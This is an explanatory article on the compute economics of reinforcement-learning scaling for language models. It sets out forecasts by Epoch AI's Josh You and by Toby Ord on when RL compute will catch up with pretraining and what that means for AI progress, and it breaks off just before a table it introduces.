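# How long reinforcement learning scaling can sustain fast AI gains: the forecasts and the evidence

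## What is being scaled, and what "runway" means

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which are adjusted during training to improve the output. Training requires an enormous amount of computation, or compute, usually measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

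Until 2024 developers used nearly all of that compute for one stage of training. Since then they have increased the compute used for another stage, reinforcement learning (RL), far faster than total training compute has grown. The resulting models are much better at mathematics, science and programming. But RL started from a very low base, and because it is part of total training compute, it can't keep growing faster than the total forever. There has been disagreement since 2025 about how long the fast growth can last and what happens to AI progress afterwards.

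### Two stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text from the ones before it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that discloses more than most, pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per token for every parameter in use, and V3 uses 37 billion parameters on any one token. Ege Erdil used these figures to estimate that the whole stage took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

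Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, but it trains the model to produce likely text, which is often not the correct answer. In the RL stage, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely. The tasks that matter most here have a verifiable reward, meaning that a program can score each attempt, for instance by comparing a number with the known answer or running a software test. Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI says such tasks are preferred because they cost less to score, and RL needs a great many scores. A computer can check a mathematical proof automatically, while a robot arm may take several minutes to try loading a dishwasher once.

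Models that have gone through much of this training write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and are called reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, made the term popular, and DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. Developers had used RL on language models before, mainly to make chatbots helpful and polite using human ratings. They still do, but the steep rise in compute has come from training on verifiable tasks.

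### One step of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek described a large RL run in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For an experimental version, R1-Zero, the company took V3 straight from pretraining and applied RL alone. Each step went like this:

1. DeepSeek drew 32 questions from its stock of problems. The model wrote 16 attempts at each, 512 in all. Attempts at the same question differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
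2. A program scored every attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it ran the code against tests. It also checked the format. Nothing graded the reasoning itself.
3. The algorithm compared each score with the other 15 for the same question. It subtracted the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation, which gives the attempt's "advantage".
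4. It then adjusted the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage became more probable, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. Two brakes kept the model from lurching: a cap on the effect of any one update, and a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one. If all 16 succeed, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, although they use as much compute as any other attempts. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) call such a group "degenerate" in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning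 Large Language Models*. The useful tasks are those the model solves only some of the time, and it uses them up as it improves.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought also grew much longer, though nobody had instructed it to write more.

Scaling RL means doing more of this. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates the number of attempts by multiplying problems per step, attempts per problem, and steps. For R1-Zero, that is 32 × 16 × 10,400, or about 5.3 million. The length of each attempt and the size of the model then determine how much compute each attempt takes. A developer can raise any of these. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, raised the number of steps. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), it released a 32-billion-parameter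 reasoning model after 750 steps, continued training to 2,300, and stopped for lack of compute while the scores were still rising.

### Why most of the compute goes on attempts

In pretraining, the text already exists, and the hardware can process thousands of tokens in parallel. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate each attempt one token at a time. *SortedRL* (2026) explains that the chips must reload the model's parameters from memory for each new token, so memory speed limits the pace more than arithmetic does. Each update also changes the model, which makes attempts from earlier versions a poorer guide to what it should do next. Developers can use one set of attempts for several updates (DeepSeek generated 8,192 at a time and split them into 16 batches), but then the model has to generate new ones.

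The best public measurements come from the Olmo models. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found that generating attempts took 87% of the energy used to post-train the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the base model it shares with its non-reasoning counterpart. Attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the training chips sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for generated text. Generation's share varies with the workload. Gholipour and colleagues found that it took 49% of step time in their own runs with shorter answers and 58% in those with longer ones, and they cite other measurements above 90%.

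These are shares of time and energy. Generation's share of raw FLOP is smaller, because it uses the chips' arithmetic units poorly. Erdil estimates that training DeepSeek's model took about as many operations to generate a token as to learn from it. RL therefore looks bigger relative to pretraining when measured in chip-hours than in FLOP. The comparison also depends on whether research is counted. By Morrison and colleagues' count, experiments and failed runs consumed 82% of the chip-hours behind Olmo 3. Here, as usual, "RL compute" covers only the run that produced the model.

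### The o1 chart

Much of the argument about RL scaling goes back to a two-panel chart in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which OpenAI published when it announced o1 on 12 September 2024. Both panels show accuracy on the AIME with one attempt per question. The left panel plots it against the compute used to train o1 by RL, and the right panel plots it against the compute the model uses to think about a question. Increasing this second kind of compute is called inference scaling. In both panels, accuracy rises steadily with compute. The finished model averaged 74% on the 2024 contest, against 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model without this training.

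Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. OpenAI removed the numbers from both axes. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord reads each axis as covering a factor of about 100. In his reading, the dots in each chart lie close to a straight line, and the RL line is the less steep of the two.

A relationship is "log-linear" if it forms a straight line on such an axis. The formula is score = a + b × log₁₀(compute), where b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose one unit of compute gives a score of 30, and b is 15. Ten units then give 45, a hundred give 60 and a thousand give 75. Each 15-point gain takes ten times as much extra compute as the one before, with 9 more units for the first, 90 for the second and 900 for the third.

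The formula also implies that points gained per year equal b times the number of tenfold increases in compute per year. In the invented example, a developer who multiplies RL compute by ten every six months gains 30 points a year, and one who needs two years for the same increase gains 7.5. Both developers follow the same line on the chart, but the second moves along it more slowly. Forecasters who accept the o1 chart can therefore still expect a slowdown.

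Scores on a test that stops at 100% cannot keep rising in a straight line forever. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 chip-hours, fits RL results with an S-shaped curve that flattens towards a ceiling. The middle of an S-curve looks straight, so the o1 chart doesn't show whether the ceiling is near or far. Newer charts have the same problem. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports log-linear gains on the training tasks and smooth gains on tasks held out of training, but its horizontal axis shows RL steps rather than compute. Each step uses more compute as attempts get longer, so a line that is straight when plotted against steps may not be straight when plotted against compute.

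### A low base, and the question it raises

Because OpenAI's axis has no numbers, readers can't tell how large RL already was relative to pretraining, which is the most important fact for forecasting. Ord suggests that RL added about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. At that level, a developer can multiply RL compute by ten and pay only about 9% more in total.

DeepSeek's disclosed settings suggest that R1-Zero's RL used little compute relative to pretraining, although the best-known estimate is much higher. Erdil estimated that the RL took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of pretraining. He flagged the size of each step as his largest uncertainty, and guessed 1,024 questions with 64 attempts each, based on DeepSeek's earlier work. DeepSeek has since disclosed that it used 32 questions with 16 attempts each, which makes each step 128 times smaller. With those settings in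 Erdil's formula, and a generous allowance for longer attempts, RL comes to roughly 1% of pretraining FLOP or less. The share was higher for Olmo 3, whose reasoning model's post-training, mostly RL, took about 97,000 chip-hours, or 9% of the 1.05 million used for pretraining.

Runway is how much longer RL compute can grow faster than total training compute, measured either in time or in factors of ten. Catch-up is the point at which RL compute equals pretraining compute. After that, a large increase in RL compute also means a large increase in total training compute, so RL's growth rate has to fall towards that of the total.

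"RL scaling is running out" can mean that one of three things is ending, and evidence about one settles little about the other two.

Fast growth in RL compute is the most predictable of them because it depends on budgets and on how much of a training run RL already uses.

Fast gains from RL could stop before compute growth slows, if models approach a ceiling or developers run short of tasks at the right difficulty. In a small example of this, Cheng and colleagues kept the base model and problems fixed and found no further improvement beyond 512 attempts per problem. The gains could also outlast the growth in compute. Josh You of Epoch AI says better data and algorithms may have produced most of the progress in reasoning models so far, in which case slower compute growth would slow progress less.

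Fast AI progress also has sources other than RL. Meta says that its rebuilt pretraining matches its previous model with less than a tenth of the compute, and developers can let a model think longer when answering. Still, a stall in RL would be noticeable if Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is right about how much RL has contributed recently. In his review of 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, he attributes most of that year's gains to developers "chewing through the overhang of this new stage", with longer RL runs on models of about the same size.

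There are three competing views of the runway. Josh You argued in 2025 that RL compute, at its growth rate then, could reach the scale of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it would grow only as fast as total compute, and progress might slow too. Ord holds that RL yields so little per unit of compute that it was good value only while RL spending was small, and that scaling it much beyond the largest training runs costs more than anyone can afford. Developers hold that RL is still early on its scaling curve and that far larger spending will bring further big gains, a view Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei set out in a January 2025 essay that You quotes.

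## The case that fast gains end when RL compute matches pretraining

In May 2025 reasoning models were less than a year old, and nobody outside the companies knew how much RL had gone into the leading ones. Josh You of Epoch AI tried to estimate from public information how much compute developers were using for RL, how fast that amount was rising, and how far it still was from the compute used in the largest training runs. He concluded that RL compute had room to grow, but probably not by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

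### The evidence behind the forecast

The growth rate comes from a single comparison, between o1 and its successor, o3. When OpenAI announced o3, its presenters showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute, in which the finished o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. The two models came out four months apart, counting from the full release of o1 in December 2024 rather than the September preview. The presenters did not say what kind of training compute the chart measured. Josh You thinks it was RL compute alone, because the chart includes an early version of o1 that scored about 25% with 10,000 times less compute than o3. Leading models struggled with AIME until late 2024, so a model with that little total training would probably get almost nothing right.

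He also needed a starting level, and OpenAI had not published one, so he used Erdil's estimate for DeepSeek's R1, whose benchmark scores were close to o1's. That estimate was 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million of chip time. R1 is only a rough substitute for o1. o1 costs far more to run, so it is probably the bigger model, and a bigger model needs more compute for every token. DeepSeek may also have been more efficient than OpenAI, because it had fewer chips and more reason to economise, or less efficient, because OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023.

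Josh You found two other models with usable disclosures, which mostly show how widely RL compute varies. Nvidia used 140,000 chip-hours for RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra, roughly 10²³ FLOP and less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. Microsoft ran 90 RL steps on Phi-4-reasoning, or about 46,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero. That took less than 10²⁰ FLOP, under 0.01% of pretraining compute. Both models scored well. But each had first been trained on worked solutions from another reasoning model, R1 for Nvidia's and o3-mini for Microsoft's, and a company at the frontier has no stronger model to copy from.

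His last clue was Amodei's essay, which described companies working to raise RL spending to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars. DeepSeek's pretraining run cost about $6 million for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so hundreds of millions would buy on the order of 10²⁶ FLOP. Amodei evidently thought nobody had reached that scale yet.

The largest training runs of any kind had only just passed that size. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, making it the first model the institute put above 10²⁶. The compute used in frontier training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would catch up within about a year and then have to slow to the same rate. Josh You added that progress in reasoning models "may" slow down after that. He thought it very likely that o3 had not reached the limit in either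 scale or ability, because OpenAI's researchers knew what was coming next and sounded confident.

### How long catch-up takes

The calculation behind the forecast fits on one line:

years to catch-up = gap ÷ (growth of RL compute − growth of total compute)

The gap between RL compute (6 × 10²³) and total training compute (4.6 × 10²⁶) is a factor of about 770, or 2.9 orders of magnitude. Josh You assumed that RL compute grows tenfold every three to five months. Total training compute also grows, by a factor of four or 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so the gap closes at RL's annual growth in orders of magnitude minus that 0.6.

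| Time for RL compute to grow tenfold | RL growth (orders of magnitude a year) | Years to catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.0 | 0.85 |
| 4 months | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 months | 2.4 | 1.6 |

These intervals end between late 2025 and late summer 2026 if counted from R1's release in January 2025. That fits his estimate that RL compute would probably match pretraining compute by 2026.

In the middle case, growth in RL compute then falls from 3 orders of magnitude a year to 0.6, so a tenfold increase takes twenty months instead of four. On the earlier hypothetical curve, where each tenfold increase adds 15 points, yearly gains would drop from 45 points to 9.

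The catch-up date depends much more on some inputs than on others. DeepSeek's later disclosures put the starting level, R1-Zero's RL compute, at roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP or less, at least twenty times below the figure Josh You used. Starting at 3 × 10²² widens the gap to 4.2 orders of magnitude but delays catch-up in the middle case by only about half a year. Epoch AI has also published a faster growth rate for total compute, roughly fivefold a year since 2020, and using it delays catch-up by less than three weeks.

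The date when RL compute catches up depends mainly on its growth rate, which Josh You observed once, between two models from one company. If each tenfold increase took twelve months instead of four, RL compute would gain on total training compute by only 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and would take seven years to catch up. Slower growth would delay that date, but it would also shrink the gains per year.

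The estimate also depends on which pretraining run RL is compared with. Grok 3 was the largest known run, and many developers build on smaller base models. Llama 3.1 405B, from which Nvidia derived Llama-Nemotron Ultra, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain. RL compute would match the pretraining compute of a base model in that class in about nine months, starting from Erdil's figure and assuming the same growth rates. The developer could then keep raising RL compute quickly until the whole run was as large as it could afford.

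### What each further tenfold costs

RL's growth would not stop dead at catch-up, because the cost of the next increase climbs gradually. Suppose RL makes up a share s of a model's training compute, and the developer multiplies RL by k while leaving pretraining alone. Total training compute then grows by a factor of

(1 − s) + ks

The pretraining part stays as it was, and the RL part becomes k times larger. For a tenfold increase (k = 10) the results are:

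| RL's share before | Growth in total training compute | RL's share afterwards | Time for fourfold annual growth to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 9% | 3 weeks |
| 10% | 1.9 times | 53% | 6 months |
| 50% | 5.5 times | 91% | 15 months |

When RL's share is 10%, the increase nearly doubles total compute. That takes about six months of ordinary growth, longer than the jump from o1 to o3 took. So RL's growth starts to slow before RL compute catches up with pretraining, unless the developer is willing to increase spending faster than the trend. These figures assume the developer freezes pretraining. A developer who also wants a larger base model has to wait longer.

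Labs pay for chip-hours, and RL accounts for a larger share of chip-hours than of FLOP. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of its paper, DeepSeek reports 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero's RL and 147,000, worth about $294,000, for the whole sequence that led to R1. The R1-Zero figure is nearly 4% of the 2.66 million chip-hours that Erdil calculates for pretraining, although its share of the FLOP is 1% or less. By the formula, ten times as much RL would have raised DeepSeek's bill by about a third, compared with the 9% calculated from a 1% FLOP share.

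In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) also assume that RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Their cost estimates for Epoch AI assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate and RL 5% to 20%, and the range in their appendix goes as low as 1%. RL therefore catches up with pretraining in cost before it does in FLOP.

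None of this includes the compute used for experiments, which could be large. Josh You warned that developers may have to run many parallel trials to learn which problems and scoring methods work, and that outsiders don't know how OpenAI counts training compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final training runs. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers.

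If experiments have to grow in step with the run they prepare for, a tenfold larger RL run also requires much more compute for experiments, and fast gains will end sooner than the formula implies. If they don't, a company that puts a tenth of its research compute into final runs could raise that share to three tenths for a while and scale RL somewhat past the trend. Ratios from three companies, all with wide error bars, aren't enough to tell which will happen. Josh You expected the experimental overhead to shrink somewhat as the method matured.

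### A one-time boost

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, accepts the catch-up mechanism and estimates its effect on the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR found that the horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and it seemed to grow faster with later models. Nesov suggested in 2025 that this acceleration was plausibly due to RL compute catching up with pretraining compute. If so, the acceleration will end when the two match, leaving time horizons less than a year ahead of the long-run trend.

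A dramatic-looking acceleration can amount to little if it is temporary. Suppose RL shortens the horizon's doubling time from seven months to four for a year. The horizon would double three times that year, compared with 1.7 times under the old trend. The old trend would have taken another nine months to produce the extra 1.3 doublings. Once the doubling time returns to seven months, the horizon stays nine months ahead of the old trend.

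A trend fitted to the models of 2025 would then overshoot when extended, because the fitted rate includes the catch-up. The size of the boost depends on how long the catch-up lasts. For example, two years of four-month doublings would put the trend a year and a half ahead. Nesov himself says only that his attribution is plausible. Longer thinking at answer time or better training data could have produced part of the acceleration, and gains from either could continue after RL reaches the scale of pretraining.

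In *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post, Nesov also raised a worse possibility, that RL might mostly elicit abilities the base model already has. Pretraining would then limit what RL can add, and the gains could run out with plenty of compute left to spend. He treated the question as open and expected an answer by about 2028. The post also projects that growth in total training compute will slow sharply around the end of the decade, which would lower the trend that RL falls back to.

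### From slower compute growth to slower progress

The arithmetic so far covers only compute. Progress will slow as well only if growth in RL compute has produced most of the gains and each further tenfold increase yields about as much as the one before.

The size of the slowdown depends on the fraction, f, of the yearly improvement in reasoning models that comes from growth in RL compute. If that growth falls to a fifth of its old rate and everything else continues as before, overall progress falls to 1 − 0.8f of its old pace. Progress therefore slows by 80% if RL compute growth accounted for all of the improvement, by 40% if it accounted for half, and by 20% if it accounted for a quarter.

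Josh You did not give f a value, and some of the public evidence suggests it could be low. DeepSeek came close to o1's scores with far less RL compute than Erdil had supposed, and Microsoft's model scored well with almost no RL compute. Neither case is a clean test, because o1's compute is secret and Microsoft's model had learned from a stronger one. The jump from o1 to o3 looks like better evidence that RL compute drives gains, but in *Slowdown After 2028* Nesov judges it very likely that OpenAI built the two on different base models. If so, the tenfold increase in RL compute was only one of the changes between them.

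The assumption that everything else carries on as before is doubtful too, because developers need compute to find better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model around this. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, and experiments use compute. After a while, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a steady share of the total, then

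growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research and development compute

Here γ is the percentage rise in time horizon for each 1% rise in training compute, and λ/β is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% of growth in experimental compute. Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues therefore infer that the multiplier linking their growth rates is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. In this model, better algorithms can't make up for slower compute growth, because algorithmic progress also slows when experimental compute grows more slowly.

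Whitfill and colleagues checked the constant multiplier on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. They plotted time horizon against compute on logarithmic axes, estimating most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, or 95% after a correction for models trained on more or less data than was optimal. The fit held over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. They call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive. It is even weaker evidence about the return on RL, because the models in each family differ in pretraining compute.

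The model also treats compute as the only bottleneck in research, which rules out a "software-only singularity", a runaway process in which AI systems keep improving AI algorithms without more chips. When Whitfill and colleagues add researchers' labour to the model in an appendix, a compute slowdown reduces progress less than proportionally, unless labour growth also slows.

The model implies a milder effect from catch-up than the 80% fall above. Its input is total research and development compute, and catch-up changes only how that compute is divided between pretraining and RL, not how fast it grows. The time horizon should therefore keep growing at its 2019 to 2025 rate. The model produces a slowdown at catch-up only if one also assumes that RL compute was worth more than pretraining compute while it was scarce, so that the shift towards RL gave a temporary lift, as in Nesov's one-time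 boost. On this reading, progress returns to its old pace after catch-up and falls below it only when growth in total compute slows. Whitfill and colleagues forecast the effect of that later slowdown. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they move the arrival of a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033.

Even a slowdown in total compute growth would take time to affect algorithmic progress. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped at once, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, partly because companies would learn to make better use of the chips and staff they already had.

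The argument assumes that each tenfold increase in RL compute is as valuable as the last, and the evidence for this was thin in May 2025. Josh You had OpenAI's charts and a similar-looking curve in DeepSeek's paper, and he knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for this kind of training. That October, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* described an S-shaped curve. If RL follows such a curve, gains could fade before RL compute catches up with pretraining. But a developer still near the bottom of the curve would gain more from each tenfold increase than from the last, which would offset some of the effect of slower compute growth. In either case, RL compute could catch up on schedule without progress slowing at the same time.

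## The case that RL compute buys too little to continue

The catch-up argument predicts when growth in RL compute has to slow, but not how much each tenfold increase helps. Ord tried to estimate that in an October 2025 essay, the basis for his view that RL was good value only while spending on it was small.

### Two slopes

Ord started from the two panels of the o1 chart. In the left panel, 100 times more RL compute raises o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%. In the right panel, 100 times more inference compute raises it from about 20% to 80%.

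He checked the RL line against the chart that OpenAI showed when it launched o3. That chart uses a different version of the AIME and covers o1 over three orders of magnitude of RL compute, then o3 over a fourth. The score rises from about 26% to 88%. The last two columns below are calculated from his readings by division.

| Curve | Score | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
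|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 20% to 80% | 100 times | 30 | 100 times |
| o1, RL | 33% to 66% | 100 times | 16.5 | about 4,300 times |
| o1 and o3, RL | 26% to 88% | 10,000 times | 15.5 | about 7,400 times |

Ord rounds the RL slope to half the inference slope. On a logarithmic axis, half the slope means twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, so the climb from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more RL compute. As a formula,

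equivalent increase in inference compute = √(increase in RL compute)

Ten times more RL compute is then worth about three times more thinking.

If this is right, o3, with ten times o1's RL compute, should match o1's scores using about a third of the tokens. OpenAI's chart comparing the two models shows roughly that. Ord also found that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. He takes this as a sign that GPT-5 had ten times more RL than o3. This evidence only weakly supports the rule, because the tenfold increase is a guess and a better base model or better data could also have reduced the number of tokens needed.

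More evidence supports the inference slope. Ord found the same rise in scores, from 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in inference compute, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the AIME and for several OpenAI models on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For some other combinations of model and test, scores level off below 80% or rise more slowly.

### The price of another GPT generation

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. He cites two studies for the estimate that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. By his rule, matching a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute takes a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute, so RL would need about that much more compute to produce a gain the size of one GPT generation.

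He illustrated this with Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips. A million times more compute would mean replacing each chip with five data centres, each holding 200,000 chips, and running them would take five years of the world's electricity production.

Yet Ord estimates that by late 2025 developers had already raised RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. In his example, the step from o1 to o3 added about 9% to OpenAI's training bill and produced a gain that would otherwise have required three times as many tokens in every answer. Once RL compute matches pre-training compute, the same gain multiplies the total training bill by 5.5.

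### The forecasts

In October 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not yet using quite as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but were probably close. He expected another tenfold increase in RL compute to bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". The paper version he wrote in November, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL compute.

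In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord predicted "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could raise RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining compute. They could then afford another tenfold increase, because OpenAI had already used ten times more pretraining compute for GPT-4.5. By his own rule, the two increases together would improve a model about as much as letting it think ten times longer, or a third of a GPT generation.

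Ord added that METR's time horizons might keep rising anyway, because people can spend more on inference and the measure ignores cost. That makes his forecast hard to test with time horizons alone. He also expected developers to keep scaling everything to some degree, and in the Tremlett and Ord thread he suggested they might divide compute between pretraining, RL and inference in a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2. The ratio matches his slopes, which show that doubling inference compute yields twice as much as doubling RL compute, and doubling pretraining compute yields three times as much. A developer who followed it would give RL a quarter of training compute, so RL would not catch up with pretraining, though Ord expected pretraining's share to fall as high-quality text runs out.

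### How much the charts can bear

Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that Ord had read his slopes off a few points on charts without numbers, and that scaling trends often depend on details outsiders can't see.

The ratio between the two slopes can be calculated without the missing numbers, as long as both axes cover the same range. Ord's November version also includes a copy of the o1 chart on which OpenAI labelled relative compute, and those labels confirm the factor of 100. The small number of points is a more serious problem. The o3 curve adds a second test, but if a newer base model produced some of o3's improvement, as Nesov's view of the two models suggests, the true RL slope is even lower than Ord's estimate.

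Percentage points are also an awkward unit. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how AI agents use extra compute, points out that the measures in established scaling laws mean the same thing at every level of compute, but raw task scores don't. Going from 88% to 98% removes five-sixths of the remaining errors, while going from 40% to 50% removes one-sixth. One correction is to replace each score with its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Ord's readings then imply that going from 20% to 80% takes about 11,000 times more RL compute on the o1 chart and about 4,500 times more on the o3 chart. His figure of 10,000 is still the right order of magnitude, so the choice of unit doesn't undermine it for the AIME.

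The gain from o1 to o3 looks different on other tests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an early version of o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, well above the 15 or 16 points per tenfold increase in compute on the AIME. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, o1 ranked at the 89th percentile of human competitors and o3 at the 99.8th. That is a gain of about 11 percentile points, but the underlying rating rose by 1,051 points, from 1673 to 2724, compared with 865 points from GPT-4o (808) to o1.

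The same paper has a result that is hard to reconcile with an exchange rate of three to one. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra RL on coding in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. The model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, and a procedure designed by OpenAI's staff picked 50 to submit. It scored 213 points out of 600. A later version of o3 wrote about 1,000 candidates for each whole problem, chose among them by a much simpler method, and scored 396 with less than a tenth of the attempts. The comparison isn't clean, because o3's attempts may have been longer, and writing many separate programs may be a worse use of inference compute than thinking longer about one. But it suggests that how much inference compute RL can replace depends heavily on the task and on how the model uses that compute.

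Epoch AI's strongest point is that better algorithms could make RL compute more effective. In the S-curve study of RL scaling, the best method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, though the study used much less compute than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope would close the gap between RL and inference in Ord's table. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL compute when it was a small part of the total cost, so o1 and o3 may show RL at its least efficient. Epoch AI advises treating the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt". But it agrees with Ord that more inference is often cheaper than more RL when a model can already solve a task with enough thinking.

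These objections mostly don't undermine Ord's description of o1 and o3, but they count against using it to predict models that OpenAI trained later, with other methods and on other tasks.

### Would RL's inefficiency flatten the line?

Ord had a theoretical reason to expect poor returns. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he compared how much information a model can learn from in each kind of training. He measured this in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

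In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token: which of about 100,000 possible tokens came next. This provides at most about 16 bits of information per token, and about 3 bits late in training, when the model can already predict most of the text. In RL on a pass-or-fail task, the model gets at most one bit for the whole attempt. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in late pretraining. For tasks that need a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less.

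Ord treats these figures as upper limits on learning, because a model may not absorb all the information available to it. A scoring program can also award partial credit, and one bit about whether a solution works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a hasty web comment.

In the October essay he wrote that the poor slope "fits with" this inefficiency. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a constant inefficiency moves a line without flattening it. Suppose RL needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same thing. Then

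score = a + b × log₁₀(compute ÷ 10,000) = (a − 4b) + b × log₁₀(compute)

The whole line drops by 4b points, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds b points. The slope falls only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on.

Ord accepted this, saying his explanation didn't have quite the right shape, and suggested a mechanism that could account for part of the effect. The length of the attempts by DeepSeek's model grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If the compute needed for each step grows in proportion to the steps already taken, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If the score rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in steps, each tenfold increase in compute raises it by half as much as it would if attempts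 stayed the same length.

RL would then need twice as many orders of magnitude as pretraining for the same gain, while Ord's figure of a million implies three times as many. The commenter guessed that the true multiple was between 1.5 and 2, and thought developers could lower it by limiting the length of attempts and paying for more and better tasks, so that the model doesn't overfit to a small set. Paying for tasks becomes better value as RL compute gets more expensive.

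### Where the million comes from

The figure of a million depends most on how much inference extra training can replace, and one of Ord's two sources for this gives a lower rate than he used. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play the board game Hex using AlphaZero, in which a program learns by playing against itself. The trained program's inference consists of searching through possible continuations before each move. On a nine-by-nine board, ten times more training compute replaced about 15 times as much search. At that rate, a hundred times more training would replace 15 × 15 = 225 times as much, whereas Ord uses 1,000. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000 times more RL compute for a GPT generation, a twentieth of his figure.

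Another problem with using this study is that AlphaZero learns entirely by RL, so Jones measured the value of RL training, not pretraining. In Hex, a tenfold increase in RL training replaced a 15-fold increase in inference, compared with a threefold increase in Ord's rule for language models. Hex is a small game with an unambiguous winner, so the result may not carry over to language models, but it does show that returns are not always steep for inference and shallow for RL.

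The next table shows how much the final figure changes under different assumptions. "Steeper RL" assumes that better algorithms have doubled the RL slope, as Epoch AI's example suggests they could. The last column assumes that RL compute has finished catching up and grows fourfold a year, the same rate as total training compute.

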